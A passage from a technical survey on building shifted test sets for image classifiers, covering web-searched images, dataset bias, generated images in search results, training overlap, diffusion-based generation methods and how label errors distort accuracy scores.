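so that, among pictures with the same caption, selection has no preference for any kind of picture. Once a person looks at the picture before deciding, this no longer holds, and typical-looking examples gain an advantage. ImageNet-V2 offers some support. Of its three versions, the ones with images that fewer workers had picked looked more like LAIONet.

Wrong labels may cause part of the drop, since a caption can mention a horse that the picture doesn't show. Shirali and Hardt respond that CLIP was about as accurate on LAIONet as on ImageNet, a difference of only 2 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because LAION's makers had used CLIP to filter the images, which gives CLIP an advantage. There is good evidence for the extra variety, but it doesn't establish exactly how much of the 5 to 12 point drop the variety causes.

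What an image looks like affects whether it enters CIFAR-10-Warehouse in at least two ways, through the colour filter and through the cleaning, and a modern search engine that analyses images adds a third. Cleaning is necessary because search results are often wrong, but it helps to ask the people doing it only whether the object is present, not whether the image is a good example of it.

### Telling the sources apart

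Researchers usually collect images from several search engines to reduce the bias of any single one. Torralba and Efros recommend this, preferably with engines from different countries, but expect it to reduce the bias only "somewhat". They would rather start with a large unlabelled collection and pay people to label it.

They also tested how much sources differ with a game they call Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections to guess which collection an image came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guessing. When they used only cars cropped from the images in five collections, it was right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing.

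Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using modern networks and much larger collections. One network identified which of three web collections, one of them from Flickr, an image came from with 84.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 33 per cent. Across different trios of collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8 per cent, for a trio in which two collections both derive from Common Crawl, to 92.7 per cent, for one that included ImageNet. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets from a single collection, and the network could then only memorise individual images.

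Liu and He concluded that the network had learned something about the content of the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attributed much of its success to differences in the original size of the collections' images. Shrinking an image to a standard size leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. They made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in one of the three collections, and gave them to networks trained to guess which collection an image came from. The networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of the textures to that collection. When they shrank every image to half the standard size and enlarged it again before training, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 70.

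They then grouped the images by content, using features from a network that is less sensitive to such traces, and checked whether the groups matched the collections. The match was 47 per cent, not far above chance. This may understate the real differences, because grouping picks up whatever varies most among the images, such as whether they show beaches or dogs, and can miss smaller differences between sources. A simple classifier trained with the labels reached 67 per cent on the same features, though it may also have used some remaining traces. The differences in content are probably larger than the grouping suggests and smaller than Liu and He thought.

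Builders can train a network to identify which search engine each image came from. If the network cannot separate Google's red trucks from Bing's, the two sets probably contain much the same pictures and hardly count as two domains. If it can, builders can resize all the images to one intermediate size and repeat the test. Sun and colleagues shrank images from seven sites to 32 pixels, so some of the differences between their domains may come from file sizes. Saleknia and Sabokrou studied the traces left by resizing at 224 pixels, and these could be weaker or stronger at 32.

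### Country and language

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) estimated which countries web images show. The researchers took English captions for twenty everyday things, such as houses and flags, from three large collections, and used a language model to infer the country from any place the caption mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the images, African countries for 3.8 per cent and South American countries for 1.8 per cent. A country's share of the images correlated strongly with its economic output (0.82).

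The language of the caption made a great difference, and South America's share was 26.4 per cent in Spanish captions from one of the collections. The method misses every picture whose caption names no place, and it was applied to training collections, not search results. But search engines also rely on the words around a picture, so a query in English probably favours English-speaking countries in a similar way. This may not matter much for frogs, but it could matter more for trucks and police cars, which look different from country to country.

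Three of the search engines used for CIFAR-10-Warehouse are Chinese, which should widen its coverage beyond what Google and Bing return. How much depends partly on the query language, since searching Baidu for trucks in Chinese may well return different trucks from searching in English.

*Invisible in Search?* (2025), which audits how Google's image search depicts Holocaust victims, is a good model for controlling these details. The researchers collected the top 50 results from 35 locations, searching in each location's official languages. They set the location through a VPN, kept only the locations where the IP address matched the declared country, and cleared the browser after every query so earlier searches could not influence later ones.

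### Generated pictures among the results

Sun and colleagues finished collecting images by 2023. Anyone running the same searches today would be searching a web with many more generated images. In October 2024, an X user posted a screenshot of Google's results for "baby peacock" in which only four of fifteen images were real, according to PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024). 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a search for the painter Hieronymus Bosch whose first result was a generated version of his *Garden of Earthly Delights*.

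People share such cases because they are bad, so they don't show how common the problem is. For text, FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) reports a study that classed roughly 35 per cent of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The figure for images could be quite different, because a page of generated text can still include real photographs.

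Search ranking may increase the share of generated images near the top of the results. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), which is mainly about text, cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that models for matching text to images rank generated images above real ones. If commercial engines use similar models, their results would have the same bias. Companies can also rank generated images lower. In early 2025 some website owners suspected that Google had begun to do this, after traffic fell for one owner's game that was illustrated with such images, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Image Search Down Ranking AI Images?* (2025) reports. The suspicion rests on a few traffic charts. Changes in ranking can alter the mixture of images that the same query returns a month later, without any notice to the user.

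Search engines can add generated images to their results pages. In August 2026, Google briefly showed images it had generated in the AI summaries that appear with search results, then stopped the test, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026). A program that saved every image on the page would have saved those too.

If a share g of the set is generated, the score is again a weighted average:

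A = (1 − g) · A_photo + g · A_gen

Sun and colleagues found that classifiers handle generated pictures comparatively easily, because the objects in them tend to be large and distinct. Suppose a classifier gets 70 per cent of the photographs right and 95 per cent of the generated pictures. If a fifth of the set is generated, it scores 75 per cent, and the builder will overestimate its robustness. If the generated pictures were stranger, and so harder than the photographs, the score would be too low. A builder who wants to study photographs has to find g, the generated share of the set, or at least show that it is small.

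Checking by hand will not reliably filter out AI-generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting them. People who clean a set of peacock images by discarding those without a peacock will also keep any convincing generated peacocks.

Automatic detectors of generated images can learn to recognise the file format instead of the generator. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that the real and generated images in the datasets used for such detectors also differ in compression and size. Websites routinely shrink and compress the pictures they publish, so a detector that relies on these cues could mistake a generated picture from a website for a real one. Before trusting a detector, a builder should test it on images of known origin that have been resized and compressed in the same way as the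 search results.

### Overlap with training data

Restricting the search to older pictures is the most reliable way to keep out generated ones, since a photograph that was already in a web archive in 2015 did not come from a diffusion model. However, older pictures are also the most likely to have been in the training data of the models under test.

LAIONet is the extreme case of overlap between test and training data. All its images come from LAION-400M, so any model trained on that full dataset was also trained on the entire test set. This is not a problem for the ImageNet models that Shirali and Hardt were testing. For other searched sets, anywhere from none to all of the images may be in a model's training data, and outsiders cannot check for copies if the model's makers keep that data private.

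It is at least possible to limit how much damage copies can do. Let o be the share of test images that a model trained on, and A_new its accuracy on the others. Even if the model gets every copied image right, its score exceeds A_new by no more than

o · (1 − A_new)

If a model is 60 per cent accurate on new images, a 5 per cent overlap between the test set and its training data adds at most 2 points to its measured accuracy. An overlap of half the test set could add 20. Overlap matters most when comparing a model trained on web data with one trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, because the web-trained model is more likely to benefit.

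Overlap is also possible for models trained on CIFAR-10. Google and Flickr were sources for both CIFAR-10-Warehouse and 80 Million Tiny Images, from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, so a photograph that has stayed online could be in both CIFAR-10's training set and a searched test set. Domains can overlap in the same way. For their domain generalization experiments, Sun and colleagues collected two training sets through Yandex, a Russian search engine they had not used for the test sets, but Yandex and Google can return the same picture.

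When the training images are available, testers should compare every test image with them before computing any score. For CIFAR-10 this takes little computation, since there are only 50,000 training images, and the test images should first be shrunk to the same 32×32 pixels. When the training data are private, the best substitute is to use photographs newer than the model, with separate evidence that a camera took them.

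### Shrinking access to the engines

Someone who wants thousands of search results usually goes through an API, an interface that accepts queries from a program and returns the results as data. The two most obvious APIs for images are disappearing. Bing's went first, on 11 August 2025, when Microsoft cut off existing connections and stopped accepting new ones, according to its *Bing Search API retirement*. Microsoft had announced the closure only three months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). The replacement gives an AI agent current web data while it composes an answer, rather than returning a ranked list of pictures. Microsoft's *SharePoint Pages* (2026) announced that people creating web pages in the company's own SharePoint software would also lose the ability to search Bing for images.

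Google's interface can return image results, but it is closed to new customers and will stop for existing ones on 1 January 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. Until then it offers 100 free queries a day, and more at five dollars per thousand. Collecting a test set this way costs little. The Google part of CIFAR-10-Warehouse needs 240 searches (10 classes × 12 colours × 2 wordings), which would cost about twelve dollars even at ten queries per search.

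Google has also restricted the customised search engines that the interface relies on. According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, new ones can cover at most 50 websites, and older ones can search the whole web only until the same date in January. Brave, which sells a competing product, dates the restriction to 20 January 2026 in *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026). Google offers a search of its full index to customers who need one, but they have to apply through a form.

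A person can still search in a browser and save pictures by hand, as the auditors of Google's Holocaust results did. This works better for a few thousand images than for 600,000. Researchers can also search a fixed public collection by caption, as Shirali and Hardt did. Anyone can repeat that search on the same data and get the same results, which isn't possible with a live search engine. However, the models under test are more likely to have been trained on the same collection.

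### Records that let others check the set

Nobody can reconstruct an image set collected through search engines from its queries alone, because engines change their rankings and close their interfaces. In their section on data collection, Sun and colleagues list the engines, search terms and colours, which is enough to understand the design, but they don't give the search dates. The results for "deer" with a red filter on Bing in 2022 can no longer be recovered unless someone saved them.

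Collectors should therefore first save the image files at their original size, before any blurring or shrinking. A log entry for each file should record the exact query and its language, the engine, the filter, the location, the date and time, the image's rank in the results, the address of the page, and any licence stated there. Rank is easy to overlook, but Torralba and colleagues needed it to report how label accuracy fell further down the results.

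A builder should also publish a cryptographic hash of every file. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a completely different code. If two laboratories' files have the same hashes, they are testing on the same images. Hashes are especially useful when licences forbid republishing the pictures, because the builder can publish the hashes and web addresses and share the files only with people entitled to inspect them. However, a hash can't be used to recover a picture that is no longer online.

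A perceptual hash can find duplicates because it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. It can miss crops and mirror images, so it helps to compare neural network features too and have a person check the closest pairs. Duplicates are common. Torralba and colleagues removed 18 per cent of their downloads because the images were blank or repeated under the same search word. They left in images repeated under different words because these were too hard to find.

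Duplicate images make a score look more precise than it is. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, a thousand independent images give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. If the thousand are 500 pictures that each appear twice, the margin is 4.4 points.

Within a domain, the builder can delete extra copies of an image. The choice is less clear across domains, because a picture that both Google and Bing return for "red truck" belongs in both sets, and deleting it from one would misrepresent that engine's results. It is better to mark the copies as a group and account for the grouping when estimating uncertainty. But if an image appears in both a training domain and a test domain, the builder has to remove it from one of them.

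To find out where a picture came from, the builder can look for its earliest dated copy, a named photographer, or camera settings saved in the file. Websites often strip those settings, so a file without them may still be a photograph, and people can forge them. Checking every image this way would take too long for a large set, but checking a random sample gives an estimate of g with a margin of error. If the checks find no generated pictures in a random sample of 200, the true share is probably below 1.5 per cent, assuming the checks would have caught any.

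## Generating shifted images with diffusion models

A builder who generates a test set knows where every image came from and doesn't depend on what people have posted online. The method determines how much else the builder controls. Written prompts are the easiest to use, but the generator still determines most of the picture. Learning a new word for each class makes the objects look more like those in a chosen dataset. Sliders add a shift gradually, and editing starts from a real photograph.

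### Plain prompts

Sun and colleagues made 37 of the domains in CIFAR-10-Warehouse with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using only text prompts. Twelve sets, one per colour, use the prompt "high quality photo of" followed by the colour and a class name. Twelve more contain cartoons, again with one set per colour. The other 13 show the ten classes in unusual settings or materials: in a cage, on a table, against a messy background, painted on a box or a T-shirt, or as a sketch, oil painting, sculpture, toy, 3D model, origami, Lego model or wooden model.

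A prompt doesn't control the details it leaves out, so naming a new place can change the object too. An aeroplane on a table, for example, will probably be a toy. Whoever builds the test set also has to decide which labels count as correct. CIFAR-10-Warehouse counts a Lego truck as a truck, but someone testing a traffic camera would not want the camera to do so.

Generators follow prompts closely because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

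ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

When w is 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. A larger w gives pictures that match the prompt more strongly but vary less. Dünkel and colleagues set w to 7.5 for CNS-Bench.

Changing a few words in a prompt can rearrange the whole picture, even from the same starting noise. The prompts "a picture of a dog" and "a picture of a dog in snow" usually produce different dogs in different poses, so only averages over many pictures are informative.

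Sun and colleagues found generated images comparatively easy to classify, and the large, distinct objects in them may not be the only reason. One of their classifiers scored 95 per cent on the coloured photographs from Stable Diffusion, 80 per cent on the images from unusual prompts and 77 per cent on the generated cartoons, compared with 40 to 49 per cent on cartoons found by search. But this classifier had been trained on Stable Diffusion images, so its high scores could also come from having learned the generator's style.

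ImageNet-D starts from plain prompts too, though its builders then kept only the images that chosen models got wrong.

### Learning a word for each class

The images a generator makes for a class name may not resemble the dataset's images for that class. Vendrow and colleagues found such mismatches in several ImageNet classes. For example, Stable Diffusion produced wolves of the wrong subspecies and arch bridges with different columns. The empty plates that misled their classifier came from the same problem.

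Their remedy is textual inversion, which adds an invented word to the generator's vocabulary. Stable Diffusion's text encoder looks up a vector for each word, or part of a word, before it processes the prompt. Textual inversion adds one new vector, v, and chooses it to minimise

E[ ‖ε − ε_ψ(x_t, t, c_v)‖² ]

Here c_v is an encoded prompt containing the new word, such as "a photo of a S", and ε_ψ is the generator's noise estimate. The average is over the example pictures, the random noise ε and the step t. The program takes a photograph of a golden retriever, for example, adds noise, has the network estimate that noise using the prompt, and adjusts v slightly to reduce the error. This error is the usual one for training a diffusion model, but here all the generator's weights stay frozen and only v changes.

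Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 of these steps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using that class's training photographs. They call the resulting system ImageNet\* and have published the learned words. To make a shifted image, they put the word for a class into an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a S in the snow". Their benchmark has 23 shifts.

| Kind of shift | Shifts | Images passing the filter (%) |
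|---|---|---|
| Place | grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks | 60–80 |
| Weather | snow, rain, fog | 48–73 |
| Lighting | bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio | 61–90 |
| Colour | blue, green, red, yellow, orange | 41–60 |
| Company | with a person, with a flower | 30–62 |
| Style | oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery | 33–67 |

An automatic filter checked each image for the object and the shift. Without any shift, 92.6 per cent passed. The researchers set the threshold for each shift separately, partly by eye, so the pass rates are only roughly comparable. Still, 30 per cent passed when the shift was an added person and 90 per cent when it was bright sunlight, so adding a person seems much harder for the generator.

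Freezing the weights protects the generator's existing abilities, so it can still draw snow after learning the new word for a dog. DreamBooth instead retrains the whole generator on the example pictures. This can capture their look more fully, but Vendrow and colleagues warn that it may make the generator worse at things it could already draw.

Dünkel and colleagues measured how much closer the learned words bring generated images to ImageNet. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through features that a neural network extracts from them:

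FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set's features. For 100 classes, the distance to ImageNet was 33.8 with ordinary class names and 27.1 with learned words. That is an improvement, but most of the distance remains. Some of it is an artefact, because FID is above zero even for two finite samples from the same source.

A learned word can also come to represent whatever else the example pictures have in common. If most photographs of a fish show an angler holding it, the word may stand for both, and a prompt for the fish "in the water" may produce an angler as well. This is useful for reproducing ImageNet with one change, but it is a drawback when testing whether a classifier recognises the fish alone.

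### Sliders that control the strength of a shift

Real snow ranges from a dusting to a blizzard, but a prompt either mentions snow or doesn't. For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues kept the learned class words and added a LoRA slider for each shift. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a way of adjusting a large network cheaply. The adjusted weights are

θ\* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where θ is the generator's original weights, θ_LoRA the learned adjustment and s the scale. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and larger values should bring more snow. The adjustment is small because it consists of products of thin matrices. A full adjustment to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has a million numbers. A rank-4 adjustment multiplies a 1,000 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 1,000 one, which takes only 8,000.

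To train a slider, they start from two descriptions, the class c ("dog") and the class with the shift, c₊ ("dog in heavy snow"). The adapted generator should produce a picture x with probability proportional to

p_θ(x | c) · p_θ(x | c₊)^η

so that it favours pictures which are likely under both descriptions. The constant η sets how much the second one counts. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability, with the sign reversed, so the noise estimates add up too. Dünkel and colleagues therefore train the slider to make

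ε_θ\*(x, c, t) match ε_θ(x, c, t) + ε_θ(x, c₊, t)

with the smallest possible squared error. Both terms on the right come from the original generator, so the slider learns what snow looks like from the generator's own response to the word and not from photographs of snow.

If implemented as written, the published sum would roughly double the noise estimate even for a shift that changed nothing. Dünkel and colleagues adapted the slider method of Gandikota and colleagues, which avoids this problem by adding the difference between two estimates. The CNS-Bench code presumably does the same.

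The slider is off for the first quarter of the denoising steps. Those steps settle the picture's layout, such as where the dog stands and how large it is, while later steps fill in the appearance. If the slider were on from the start, it could move the dog or replace it with another. Starting it later makes it possible to add more and more snow while keeping roughly the same dog in the same pose, as long as the starting noise is the same. However, heavy snow may also hide a dog's legs or lead photographers to stand closer, and a slider that acts late can't easily change the composition to match.

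CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each class needs its own slider for each shift, so there are 1,400 sliders, which took about 2,000 GPU hours to train. Running each slider with 50 starting noises at six scales from 0 to 2.5 produced 420,000 images. Filtering left 192,168, or 32,028 at each scale. Because each starting noise produces a series of six related images, the precision of a score depends more on the number of series (32,028) than on the number of images.

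In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24 per cent of images at scale 1, 49 per cent at 1.5, 76 per cent at 2 and 84 per cent at 2.5. A classifier that does well at scale 1 has therefore been tested mostly on images with no obvious shift. Raising the scale by 0.5 increased the CLIP-measured shift in only 73 per cent of cases. Because the scale does not physically measure snow, scale 2 may mean deep snow for one class and a light covering for another. Comparing classifiers on the same images is therefore safer than comparing classes at the same scale.

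Dünkel and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They took the difference between the text vectors for the two descriptions and added it to the prompt's vector in increasing amounts. This worked for some classes, but for others the images became unrealistic or the shift did not grow steadily. Another advantage of sliders is that a builder can combine two, for example to make a snowy cartoon.

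### Editing existing photographs

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, start from a real, labelled photograph and change one element of it. Their program works in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model rewrites the caption, changing only the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from photo to painting, for example).
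3. A filter discards rewrites that alter the labelled object.
4. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.

For step 2, they fine-tuned a smaller language model on about 600 example rewrites from GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model made the requested type of change in 89 per cent of 500 sampled captions.

Step 4 requires starting noise that leads back to the original photograph. One can find it approximately by running a deterministic version of the denoising process in reverse. But when the generator then runs forwards with strong guidance, small errors accumulate and the result drifts away from the photograph. A technique called null-text inversion corrects the drift by adjusting the vector for the empty prompt, ∅_k, separately at each step k, to minimise

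‖z_{k−1} − S_{k−1}(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

Here z_{k−1} is the point the reverse run reached at that step, and S is one denoising step from the current point ẑ_k. The generator's weights stay frozen.

Once the generator can reproduce the photograph, a technique called prompt-to-prompt edits it. It reuses the original picture's attention maps, which record how each word influences each part of the picture, so the parts that belong to unchanged words stay roughly in place. Reusing the maps for more steps preserves more of the photograph. Replacing a background requires changing more of the photograph than replacing a collar, so the program tries several settings and uses CLIP to check that the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption.

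Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. In the table, "reconstructed" means the photograph went through inversion without an edit. For the random edits, a language model replaced one randomly chosen word of the caption.

| Model | Original (%) | Reconstructed (%) | Random edits (%) | Targeted edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
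| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The reconstructions are a good control for inversion, which barely reduced the models' performance on average. They don't control for the editing step, which could leave visible flaws where the picture changes. The random edits partly control for this. They caused a drop of only 1.0 point for ResNet-50, compared with 5.8 for the targeted edits, so editing flaws probably explain little of its loss. CLIP lost 6.1 points to random edits and 8.0 to targeted ones, so most of its drop could come from flaws or from sensitivity to almost any change of content.

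The ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same sled pulled by schnauzers, which suggests that it relied on the breed. Some edits went wrong. Changing a typewriter into a stapler removed the space bar, which was the object named in the image's label. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular. Fifteen people assessed 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95 per cent of them, but gave the edits only 3.7 out of 5 for success. Background edits did worst, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

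Mofayezi and Medghalchi use null-text inversion too, but write the edits by hand. They sort ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as animals, tools and food, and give each group prompts that suit it, so that a chair can become metal but a dog can't. The prompts cover drawing styles, weather, colour, texture and context, including deserts, the Moon and Mars. They edited 1,000 validation photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3 per cent on the originals to 60.7 after changes of context, 58.1 after weather, 55.0 after colour, 50.3 after texture and 40.0 after drawing style.

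These drops are harder to interpret than the ones from LANCE, because Mofayezi and Medghalchi report no accuracy on unedited reconstructions. Their texture prompts also apply only to furniture, tools and buildings, whereas the 73.3 per cent covers all the groups, so some of the texture drop may reflect harder classes. Mofayezi and Medghalchi say that a failed edit leaves the photograph undamaged. That keeps the label correct, but it also leaves unshifted pictures in the shifted set, which makes the drop look smaller than it should.

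### What each method holds fixed

| Method | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The wording | The object's look, pose and surroundings |
| Learned class word | The typical look of the class in a dataset | The individual object, its pose and surroundings |
| LoRA slider | The early layout of one generated picture | Appearance, including anything the generator associates with the shift |
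| Edited photograph | Most of one real photograph | The edited element and anything the generator associates with it |

Sliders and edits produce matched pairs, which give more precise results than separate samples. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them it gets the original right and the shifted version wrong, and in 20 the reverse. The drop is 8 points. For pairs, with b changes from right to wrong and d from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

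√[ (b + d)/n − ((b − d)/n)² ] / √n

which here gives a 95 per cent margin of about 2.1 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 images, the margin was about four. A builder could also list the 100 pairs and look at what changed in each, which isn't possible with plain prompts.

Matching doesn't remove a confounding shift that the generator adds every time, such as the lifeguard's muscles. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for sliders, writing that a failure can't always be attributed to the intended shift alone. Edited photographs are arguably the most realistic, since most of each picture came from a camera. But they are limited to the scenes in ImageNet, and editing handles large changes, such as a new background, least well.

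### What generators leave out

Guidance reduces variety for a reason that one can read off its formula. By Bayes' rule, exaggerating the difference between the two noise estimates is roughly the same as drawing pictures with probability proportional to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w−1)

The second factor is how strongly the picture x suggests the prompt c. For example, two pictures might be equally common among photographs of dogs, but one suggests "dog" with probability 0.9 and the other, perhaps of a dog half hidden behind a sofa, with probability 0.6. At w = 7.5 the exponent is 6.5, so guidance makes the clear picture (0.9/0.6)^6.5, or about 14, times as common as the other. The formula is idealised, because the sampler applies guidance separately at each noise level, but it shows the direction of the bias. Guidance favours easily recognised pictures, as do search-engine rankings and annotators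 who prefer good examples. A prompt that begins "high quality photo" probably strengthens this bias.

When a prompt doesn't mention the viewpoint or the lighting, the generator uses its defaults. These can differ even between versions of one generator. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares 14 accelerated generators with the slower ones they replace on the colour, background, lighting and viewpoint they give to 48 objects. A builder who switches to a faster model halfway through a project should make a similar check, because a change in defaults could be mistaken for an effect of the shift being tested.

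Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, can miss a lack of variety within classes. It rises when a standard network classifies each picture confidently and the pictures as a whole spread over many classes. *GenSyn10* reports a score of 8.77 for its images, against about 11.2 for the real CIFAR-10, and takes this as a sign that they preserve class diversity. But a generator that repeated one perfect picture per class could also score well. Training a classifier on the images is a more demanding check. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a classifier trained only on pictures from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast recent generator, correctly classified 12 per cent of ImageNet-V2 photographs in a 100-class test, compared with 66 per cent for one trained on real photographs. Missing variety is a likely cause, though oddities in the generated pictures could have contributed.

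Generators also handle uncommon classes less well. Dünkel and colleagues trained extra sliders for ten common object categories and found that these categories tolerated stronger shifts than the others, perhaps because such objects appear more often in the training data of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Vendrow and colleagues had a related problem with a dataset of aircraft types. Labels like "E-170" could confuse the generator, so they had to start each learned word from "airplane" instead. If images of rare classes fail the filter more often, the finished test set will mostly measure performance on common ones.

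Some generated images partly copy training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 of its training images and searched the training data for close matches to its output. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88 per cent, closely resembled a training image, and copying was common among them. The copies often reproduced only an object or a background. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt reproduced a particular sofa about a fifth of the time.

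The true rate is probably higher, since Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. But training captions may contain phrases that trigger copying more often than a plain "photo of a dog" would. Repetition in the training data also seems to make copying more likely, as the closely matched training images appeared there 34 times on average, compared with about 12 for a typical image. The team found no significant copying in a smaller diffusion model trained only on ImageNet.

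Copying by the generator is mainly a problem for a test set when the classifier was trained on the same web images. If 2 per cent of the test images are copies, a classifier that is 60 per cent accurate on new images could gain at most 0.8 percentage points. The gain could be larger for classes where the generator relies on a few pictures repeated many times in its training data.

### Generators current in 2026

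Most of the test sets described here come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. Image generation has since become much better and far more common. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Developers can choose between two new models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst. Other current generators include FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage and HiDream.

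A builder can use OpenAI's models for prompting and editing but can't apply textual inversion or sliders to them, because both methods need access to the generator's weights. A company can also change or withdraw a hosted model, as Microsoft and Google did with their search interfaces. Generators with downloadable weights avoid both problems. Another laboratory can produce nearly the same picture if it uses the same weights, prompt, starting noise, guidance and number of steps, so builders should publish these along with the images.

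Test sets from newer generators exist, but they mostly imitate existing datasets and don't apply controlled shifts. *GenSyn10*, for example, follows CIFAR-10, including its split between training and test images. Odunlami and colleagues built a set to compare realistic generated images with real ones, and a classifier could tell the two apart with very high confidence. Unlike CNS-Bench, neither set includes base images and graded levels of snow. The older benchmarks therefore remain the main examples of controlled generation, though their images are no longer typical of what generators can produce.

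Better generators still leave recognisable marks on their images. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to distinguish images by FLUX.2, HiDream, HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image with 100 per cent accuracy, and a two-layer network reached 98.8 per cent. FLUX.2's images remained identifiable when the researchers changed its guidance and number of steps. Simple classifiers using CLIP and DINOv2 features, which mostly capture content, did better than chance but made many more mistakes, so much of the mark probably lies in fine visual detail.

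A classifier under test may respond to such details too. Repeating a test with several generators shows whether a drop in performance depends on one of them. Agreement between generators is limited evidence, however, because they may have been trained on many of the same web images and so leave out the same things.

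## Checking that images match their labels

Image generators sometimes produce a convincing picture of the wrong object. *GenSyn10* reports that HunyuanImage, one of its three generators, occasionally drew a bull when the prompt asked for a bullfrog. The researchers found these errors by looking through the images, then added scientific names to the prompts and regenerated the images. If the bulls had stayed in the test set, classifiers would have been marked wrong for not labelling them as frogs.

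### How wrong labels change a score

Write e for the share of out-of-class images in a test set and a for a classifier's accuracy on the valid images, which do show the object their label names. Write b for how often the classifier gives an out-of-class image its nominal label, the one the builder assigned. The measured accuracy is then

A = (1 − e)·a + e·b

which differs from a by −e(a − b).

A classifier's prediction usually doesn't match the label on an out-of-class image, so wrong labels usually lower the score. Suppose a classifier gets 80 per cent of valid base images right and 75 per cent of valid snowy ones, so snow lowers its accuracy by five points. If 1 per cent of the base images and 15 per cent of the snowy ones are out-of-class, and its predictions never match the labels on those images, the measured accuracies are 79.2 and 63.8 per cent. The measured drop is about 15 points,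 three times the real drop.

Sometimes b is well above zero. A picture labelled "dog sled" may show a snowy track and no sled, and a classifier that associates snow with sleds will be marked correct for predicting "dog sled". This can reverse a ranking: with the same 15 per cent of out-of-class images, a second classifier with an accuracy of 72 per cent on valid images and a b of 20 per cent would score 64.2, just ahead of the better classifier's 63.8.

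A builder who knows e but not b can only bound the true accuracy:

(A − e)/(1 − e) ≤ a ≤ A/(1 − e)

If the score is 63.8 per cent and e is 15 per cent, a is between 57 and 75 per cent. That range is too wide to be very useful, so it is better to remove the out-of-class images.

Out-of-class images are also more common among a classifier's apparent failures than in the whole set. They make up e(1 − b)/(1 − A) of those failures. If 2 per cent of the images are out-of-class, b is zero and the classifier gets 95 per cent of the valid ones right, then 29 per cent of its apparent failures are label errors.

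A classifier's very high score on a test set is evidence that the labels are good. One classifier scored 96.86 per cent on *GenSyn10*, so at most about 3 per cent of the test images can be out-of-class, provided the classifier never matched a wrong label. This check doesn't work for a deliberately hard test set, because a low score could come from difficult images or from wrong labels.

### Filtering with CLIP

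Sun and colleagues cleaned their searched images by hand, but people who generate hundreds of thousands of pictures usually want an automatic filter. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP for this. For a picture of a golden retriever in snow, their filter measures the picture's similarity to each of the phrases "a photo of a golden retriever" and "a photo in the snow". It discards the picture if either similarity falls below a threshold.

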